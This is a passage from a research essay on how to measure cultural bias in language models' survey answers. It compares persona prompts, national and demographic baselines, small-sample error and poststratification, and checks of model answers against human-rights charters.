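The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full set of eight traits. There are 56 ways to choose three traits but only one way to choose all eight, so the best of the 56 will tend to score higher by luck. This can't explain the whole result, because there are 70 ways to choose four traits, yet on toxicity the best set of four did not beat the best smaller sets. There is also only one prompt with no traits, and it often scored best.

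Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the traits most strongly associated with differences in people's ratings were not reliably the ones that helped models match those ratings. None of the 25 correlations they calculated between the two was statistically significant. On offensiveness, for instance, men and women often disagreed about which words mattered, but adding gender to the prompt did not improve the match. If the same is true of values surveys, a trait could be strongly associated with people's answers even though adding it to the prompt doesn't help a model match them.

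### Better averages through stereotypes

Larger models seem to make better use of a respondent's profile. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 WVS respondents, including age, education, occupation, socio-economic status and continent. They asked each model 55 questions, with and without the profile, and correlated its answers with each respondent's.

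| Model | No profile | Profile | People pulled toward their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% |

The profile improved the match for five of the seven models. The two that got worse were the smallest, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Size may explain why the studies of American respondents and of text ratings found so little benefit, since their models had at most 13 billion parameters.

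The respondents' locations may be another reason the two studies' results differ. Zhong and colleagues used respondents from several continents and told the models each person's continent, so part of the gain could come from knowing that someone lived in Africa and not in Europe. Taday Morocho and colleagues used only Americans, so naming the continent could not have helped. Neither study varied geography and education separately, and a continent is too broad to stand in for a country.

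The last column shows how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's real answers were. Two people picked at random from the same group would give about 50%. To check that higher rates were tied to the groups themselves, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For the five models that improved, the real rate was higher than chance for all six traits. They conclude that these models improve by stereotyping, replacing the individual with a typical member of the group.

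This is a serious defect in a personal assistant but less serious in research on group averages. Someone who knows only a person's age, schooling and continent can hardly do better than guess the group's typical answer, and a perfect forecaster with that information would score 100% in the last column. Five of the seven models also made the differences between groups larger than they are among people, which is more worrying. When a label changes such a model's answers a lot, part of the change may be exaggeration.

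Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with an invented conversation about careers or investments, written to suit the same person. The average rate of pull toward the group fell from 66.2% to 43.8%, and the model's answers usually matched people's answers slightly less well than with the profile. The answers therefore depend on how a prompt conveys a person's traits as well as on the traits themselves.

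### Why "left school at 14" may have little effect

The country label generally changed answers more than the age and gender labels did in *Whose Norms?*, and it moved two of the three models' answers by several points on the question about God. It is less clear how country compares with education, because neither study measured the effect of changing the education label alone.

A stronger response to country would not show that nationality explains the models' default answers. People write much more about what Americans or Chinese people believe than about what people who left school at 14 believe. A model could learn national differences from this writing and respond strongly to "Chinese" even if its default answers reflected the views of educated people in every country.

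If a model's answers change little when it is told that a respondent "left school at 14", a lack of training text by such people could also be the reason. Early school leavers probably write less of the text models are trained on, so what a model learns about them may come mainly from graduates. It might then reproduce graduates' ideas of their opinions, or give its default answers.

The problem may equally lie in the prompt. A Slovak who left school at 14 in the 1960s may have had as much schooling as her neighbours, while an American who did so recently would be very unusual. "Left school at 14" thus describes people in quite different positions, and "lower education" is vaguer still. A model may have learned the difference but fail to use it when a prompt gives only a short list of traits.

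To tell whether a model's errors come from missing training text or a poor prompt, researchers could ask it what percentage of early school leavers in a country would choose each option, then compare that estimate with its answers when it plays individual early school leavers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a finding by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that models could often describe the distribution of a group's opinions but failed to reproduce it when answering as individual members. An accurate estimate alongside poor answers in role would point to the prompt. If both were wrong, missing text would be more likely, although a small model might fail at both tasks for other reasons.

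## Choosing between national and demographic baselines

Whether a model looks Western depends partly on whom researchers compare it with. Every baseline, national or demographic, is a weighted average of the same small groups of people. Suppose that researchers divide the world's adults into cells, each made up of the people in one country c who belong to one group g, such as Egyptian graduates under 35. If p(c, g) is the distribution of answers in a cell, then

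baseline = Σ w(c, g) × p(c, g)

where the weights w(c, g) add up to 1. A national baseline for Egypt gives each Egyptian cell its share of Egypt's adults and every other cell a weight of 0. A baseline of the world's graduates gives a weight of 0 to everyone without a degree. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding who counts and how much.

The two invented countries from the earlier example show how much the weights matter. In country A, the average answer was 0.8 among educated people and 0.6 among everyone else. In country B, the averages were 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose also that B has four times as many adults as A, and that the internet reaches all of A's educated people and 90% of its other people, but only 90% of B's educated people and 30% of its other people. Within each of these four groups, internet users answer like everyone else.

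| Baseline | A, educated | A, others | B, educated | B, others | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's adults | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B's adults | 0 | 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Adults of both countries | 10% | 10% | 8% | 72% | 0.40 |
| A's internet users | 53% | 47% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B's internet users | 0 | 0 | 25% | 75% | 0.38 |
| A, reweighted to a common mix | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
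| B, reweighted to a common mix | 0 | 0 | 30% | 70% | 0.39 |
| Users of one product | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.62 |

A model that answers 0.8 is 0.40 away from the adults of both countries combined, but 0.18 away from the product's users. The gap between the countries is 0.37 for all adults, 0.33 for internet users and 0.27 at the common mix. Each person's answers stay the same across these comparisons, which differ only in who is included and how they are weighted.

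### Five baselines

Comparing a model with each country's adults shows which national averages its answers are closest to. This helps a government compare a chatbot's answers with its citizens' views, but it doesn't show which people in the country the model resembles. Models can also be trained to match national populations. *PALMs* (2026) describes training a separate model for each of five countries, including India and Brazil, on about 92,000 to 193,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each pair includes a persona, so the data don't treat all Indians as alike, but a single model still has to represent all of India.

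A baseline of the world's adults shows how closely a model matches humanity as a whole. It requires weights for population size, because surveys sample similar numbers of people in large and small countries. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN), which catalogues survey data, lists such weights for the WVS. They are about 54,097 for each of 1,528 German respondents (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023) and about 15,585 for each of 1,257 Romanians (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024). The totals are 82.7 million and 19.6 million, roughly the countries' whole populations including children, so countries with many children get slightly more weight than a count of adults would give them.

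Weighting countries by population gives small countries almost no influence on the results. Wightman and colleagues rejected population weights for their European study because they did not want the largest countries to dominate. Their alternative overrepresents small countries relative to their population. Cyprus counted almost a quarter as much as Italy, although Italy has more than forty times as many people.

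To test whether a model resembles the people who could have written its training text, researchers can compare it with internet users in each country. Restricting the baseline to internet users hardly changes it in rich countries but leaves out most people in poor ones. It also shifts some weight from women to men, since ITU estimates that 79% of men and 74% of women worldwide use the internet.

Reweighting countries to the same mix of education, age and internet use shows whether they would still differ if those factors were equal. The result does not describe any real population, and it depends on the mix researchers choose. It can also hide differences that a country's own schools and laws have produced.

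A company may care most about its product's actual users and choose them as the baseline. Outsiders seldom know who these users are, and even the company must decide whether to count each person once or each conversation once, which would give heavy users more weight. This baseline leaves out people who tried the product and gave up, so a product could improve its score by losing the users it suits least. It also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. Wightman and colleagues point out that companies build models into content moderation and information retrieval, where the models' role is hard to see.

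### Small cells

A baseline's reliability depends on the data in each of its cells. For 2017–2022, the World Values Survey set an effective sample size of 1,200 for countries with more than two million people and 1,000 for smaller ones. "Effective" means the sample should be as precise as a simple random sample of that size. If researchers divided 1,200 respondents into 24 equal cells by sex, age and education, each cell would contain 50 people.

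The 95% margin of error for a percentage p in a sample of n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If half the respondents agree with a statement, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points for 1,200 people, ±14 for 50 and ±22 for 20. For the difference between two cells of 50 people, such as similar graduates in two countries, it is about ±20 points. Cells vary in size, so some will contain far fewer than 50 people.

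Averaging over many questions makes the estimates more precise. In the European study, individuals' alignment scores had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the average score of a cell of 50 people has a margin of about ±0.017. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the 0.0896 between Sweden and Bulgaria, but not the 0.0095 between women and men.

When researchers compare a model's distribution of answers with a group's, a rare group can also appear less like the model merely because the survey reached few of its members. If exactly half of a group says yes and a model also says yes half the time, the true similarity score is 1. But a sample of 20 people will rarely split ten to ten, and any other split lowers the score. The average score would be about 0.91 in samples of 20 and 0.99 in samples of 1,200.

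*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede recommended 50 responses for calculating a score on one of his cultural dimensions, and that most of his own samples were in the hundreds. Each dimension combines several questions, so 50 people may be enough for a rough score but not for comparing answers to a single question.

### Estimating small cells from larger ones

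Multilevel regression with poststratification, which Gelman and Little proposed in 1997, can partly compensate for cells with few respondents. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) describes its two steps. First, a regression predicts each cell's answer from traits such as country, age and education. It combines this prediction with the cell's actual answers, and relies more on the prediction when the cell has few respondents. Researchers then multiply each cell's estimate by its share of the population, taken from a census or similar source, and add up the results. This is the same weighted sum that defines a baseline.

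In a simple version, the estimate for a cell of n people is

λ × cell's own average + (1 − λ) × prediction, where λ = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

σ² is the variance of individual answers within a cell, and τ² is the variance of the cells' true averages around the predictions. Suppose 30% of 20 Egyptian graduates say divorce can be justifiable, and the regression predicts 50%. If σ² is 0.25 and τ² is 0.01, λ is 0.44 and the estimate is 41%. With 500 graduates, λ would be 0.95 and the estimate 31%. For the cell of 20, the margin of error falls from ±22 points to about ±15 if the regression is right.

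Ordinary poststratification, the simple reweighting in the earlier two-country example, does not borrow information in this way. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) compares poststratification weights with the weights implied by a multilevel regression, which are in effect closer to 1. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) calls this borrowing partial pooling, in contrast to estimating every cell separately.

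The method assumes that groups with few respondents resemble the regression's predictions for them. This is a problem when researchers want to test whether graduates think alike across borders. If the survey includes few Egyptian graduates and the regression gives education the same effect in every country, its estimate for them will draw on graduates elsewhere and could create the similarity being tested. Researchers should let the effect of education vary by country, although with few respondents the estimates will still move toward the common pattern.

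The method also needs population figures for every cell. A census may count people by age and education together, but figures that also include internet use are harder to find. The method also cannot correct for differences in views between graduates who take part and those who refuse.

### Arguments for demographic baselines

Demographic baselines can show which groups within a country a model fails to match. Wightman and colleagues found that Europeans who did not see themselves as part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below the average, a difference that national averages would not show. The researchers also warn that treating the majority's values as a country's profile disregards minorities.

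da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, show what a good national match can conceal. They used the design and human data of Boelaert and colleagues, which divide WVS respondents into as many as 687 cells by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They told models to answer as people from each cell, then measured three things:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers in each cell.
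- Adaptability compares the size of the differences between cells in the model's answers and in the survey.
- Structure shows whether the same pairs of cells are similar or different in both.

A model that gives every cell the national average can match the country perfectly while showing no differences between groups. Another might reproduce differences of the right size but assign them to the wrong groups, for example by giving graduates the answers of people who left school early. Both would score 0 on the overall measure, the cube root of the product of the three scores.

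Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of obtaining answers, median accuracy was about 0.83, but the median structure score was about 0.06. Sampling noise in small cells could explain part of the low structure score, since even a perfect model could not reproduce random differences between cells. The test included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so the problem is not confined to older models. These results concern imitation, not the answers models give by default.

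When da Silva and colleagues trained models further on Mexican survey answers, the match with the centre of the Mexican data improved by 0.038 on average, but the overall measure for Mexico fell by 0.010. A company that checked only the match with the centre would have seen the improvement and missed the decline. The centre also depended on a choice of weights, because it counted every cell equally, however many Mexicans belonged to it.

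A model can match every group's answers on every question and still miss how those answers are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, give the example of a model that correctly estimates support for each of two policies but misses that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. They compared a small model given persona prompts with versions tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups. The tuned versions came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but neither approach fully reproduced the relationships between answers. To avoid treating a nation as if everyone in it thought alike, researchers who use demographic baselines therefore also need to examine how opinions combine within each group.

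### Arguments for national baselines

Differences between countries can remain after adjusting for people's backgrounds, as they did in Europe. If a model is farther from Bulgarian graduates than from Swedish ones, a baseline that pools all graduates will obscure the difference. It would treat graduates as if they all thought alike, the same mistake critics find in national averages.

Laws and institutions are also national. Voters in one country elect the parliament that decides on divorce or abortion, and a government that buys a chatbot for its schools answers to those voters. For that purchase, the country's adults are a better baseline than the world's young graduates, because each citizen counts equally whether or not they went to university. But schoolchildren would be the actual users, so the government should look at both groups.

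The choice of groups can also hide some viewpoints. Wightman and colleagues cite the communication scholar Brenda Dervin, who argues that researchers invent the categories they use to describe people. Some minorities share a viewpoint that doesn't correlate with age, schooling or income, so a demographic baseline would miss them as well. Nationality is an imperfect category, but it's easier to define consistently across countries than "educated" or "middle class".

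Neither baseline can replace the other, because national baselines are better suited to national decisions, while demographic baselines are needed to find out which groups within a country a model serves badly. To explain Western skew, researchers need data for each demographic group in each country.

### Internet users and the missing offline population

A developer might argue that a model trained on web text should be compared only with people who use the web, and that the Western skew appears only because the comparison includes people who never had a chance to contribute. Critics object that restricting the comparison in this way removes the skew by definition, while offline people remain unrepresented.

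The objection is fully right about a narrower baseline, the people who wrote the training text. If researchers weight each cell by the amount of text it supplied, a model that reproduces the average view in its training data will match the baseline perfectly, regardless of who wrote that data. The match would show that the model had learned from its data, but not whether the data represented people fairly.

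Restricting the comparison to internet users in general may not remove the skew, because most users write little and users in different countries may disagree. In the invented example, this restriction reduced the gap between A and B only from 0.37 to 0.33. Researchers have to measure how much the gap shrinks in real data.

Even if using a demographic baseline reduced the measured skew to zero, the two billion people whom ITU counts as offline would still be missing. Officials and employers already use models to help make decisions that affect some of them. Others will soon be users themselves, since the number of people online rose from 6.1 billion to 6.3 billion in a year. Unequal internet access can explain a skew, but it doesn't justify it. Similarly, if a hospital tested a drug only on men because only men volunteered, doctors would still lack evidence about women.

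### Resemblance and what a model should say

An alignment score measures how closely a model resembles a baseline, but deciding whether the model should match it requires a judgement about facts, rights or the purpose of the product. The European study includes a question on whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. A model that answers it accurately may score lower against people who are mistaken, and changing its answer to raise the score would make it less reliable. Other questions, such as how much tradition matters to someone, have no single answer that is correct for everyone.

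The choice of baseline matters more when human rights are involved. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put WVS questions to five models and ranked countries by how similar their people's answers were to each model's. They calculated Kendall correlations between this ranking and rankings on each WEIRD trait. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also had three language models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and took the majority verdict.

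| Model | Correlation with being Western | Correlation with democracy | Answers judged to violate the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that wider cultural representation may bring a greater risk of discriminatory answers. BLOOM, trained on text in 46 languages, was the least WEIRD model and had the most violations, which included agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Their abstract reports an extra risk of 2% to 4% for BLOOM and Qwen, which is consistent with the models' percentage-point differences from GPT-4.

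The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. GPT-3.5 had the highest correlations with being Western and with democracy, yet its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's. It also had the highest violation rate of the five models, 16.7%, under the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) human rights declaration. The models differ in size, age and tuning as well as in how Western they are. A model that often answers at random would look less Western and agree with some discriminatory statements, even if it had learned nothing about other cultures.

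The judging adds uncertainty, because Zhou and colleagues checked 150 verdicts by hand and found 91% of them correct, and the 9% error rate is larger than any difference between the models. Three of the tested models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, also served as judges. In some verdicts, the judges seem to have mistaken describing a violation for endorsing it. For example, they flagged the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, although someone who condemns this could give the same answer.

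Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajikistan's national average would accept such violence in about three-quarters of its answers. The survey accurately records what people said, but that is no reason for a developer to adopt their view. A national average also gives women's answers no extra weight, even though the violence is against them.

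Rejecting that answer doesn't mean treating Western opinion as the standard. Zhou and colleagues also used charters from Africa, the Arab world and Southeast Asia, and consider the core principles of those charters largely the same as the Declaration's. They suggest Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, as a partial remedy. Such principles could rule out support for violence while allowing different views on family life or religion. Someone would still have to choose the principles and decide how much disagreement to allow, and surveys can inform those decisions but not settle them.

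### How to report a comparison

Researchers should first state exactly which countries and age groups the baseline covers, when the survey took place, how they defined each group and what weights they used. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on demographic representativeness, starts from how little is known about the extent to which models reflect people's demographic attributes and behaviour. Vague labels make this harder to establish. Williams and colleagues, for instance, followed a Reddit forum's definition of "old people" as those born in or before 1980, which includes people who were in their late thirties when the WVS interviewed them.

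A baseline labeled with a country's name can be just as misleading if the sample covers only part of the population. The human data in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) came mostly from university students, so the paper largely compared students from different societies. Telling the models to answer as students would improved their accuracy only a little. This does not show that students and other adults agree, because persona prompts often have little effect.

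Researchers should report country and subgroup gaps together. For each country, a table should show the model's score for graduates and non-graduates, younger and older people, and internet users and people offline. Placing the countries side by side lets readers compare graduates in one country with graduates in another. The table should also give the number of respondents and margin of error for each score, and mark estimates that rely heavily on a regression.

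Researchers should report results under at least two sets of weights. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* does this for a model's imitation of 45 demographic groups. The average score was 0.792 when every group counted equally and 0.809 when larger groups counted for more. The two averages are close, but the groups' scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.84, and neither average shows the lowest score.

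The two most useful sets of weights for studying Western skew are each country's actual mix of adults and a single mix applied to all countries. Comparing the results shows how much demographic differences between countries affect the measured skew. For claims about the whole world, researchers should compare weighting countries by population with weighting them equally. If a result changes, they should say which weights it depends on. Publishing each cell's distribution of answers and number of respondents would let readers calculate other baselines.
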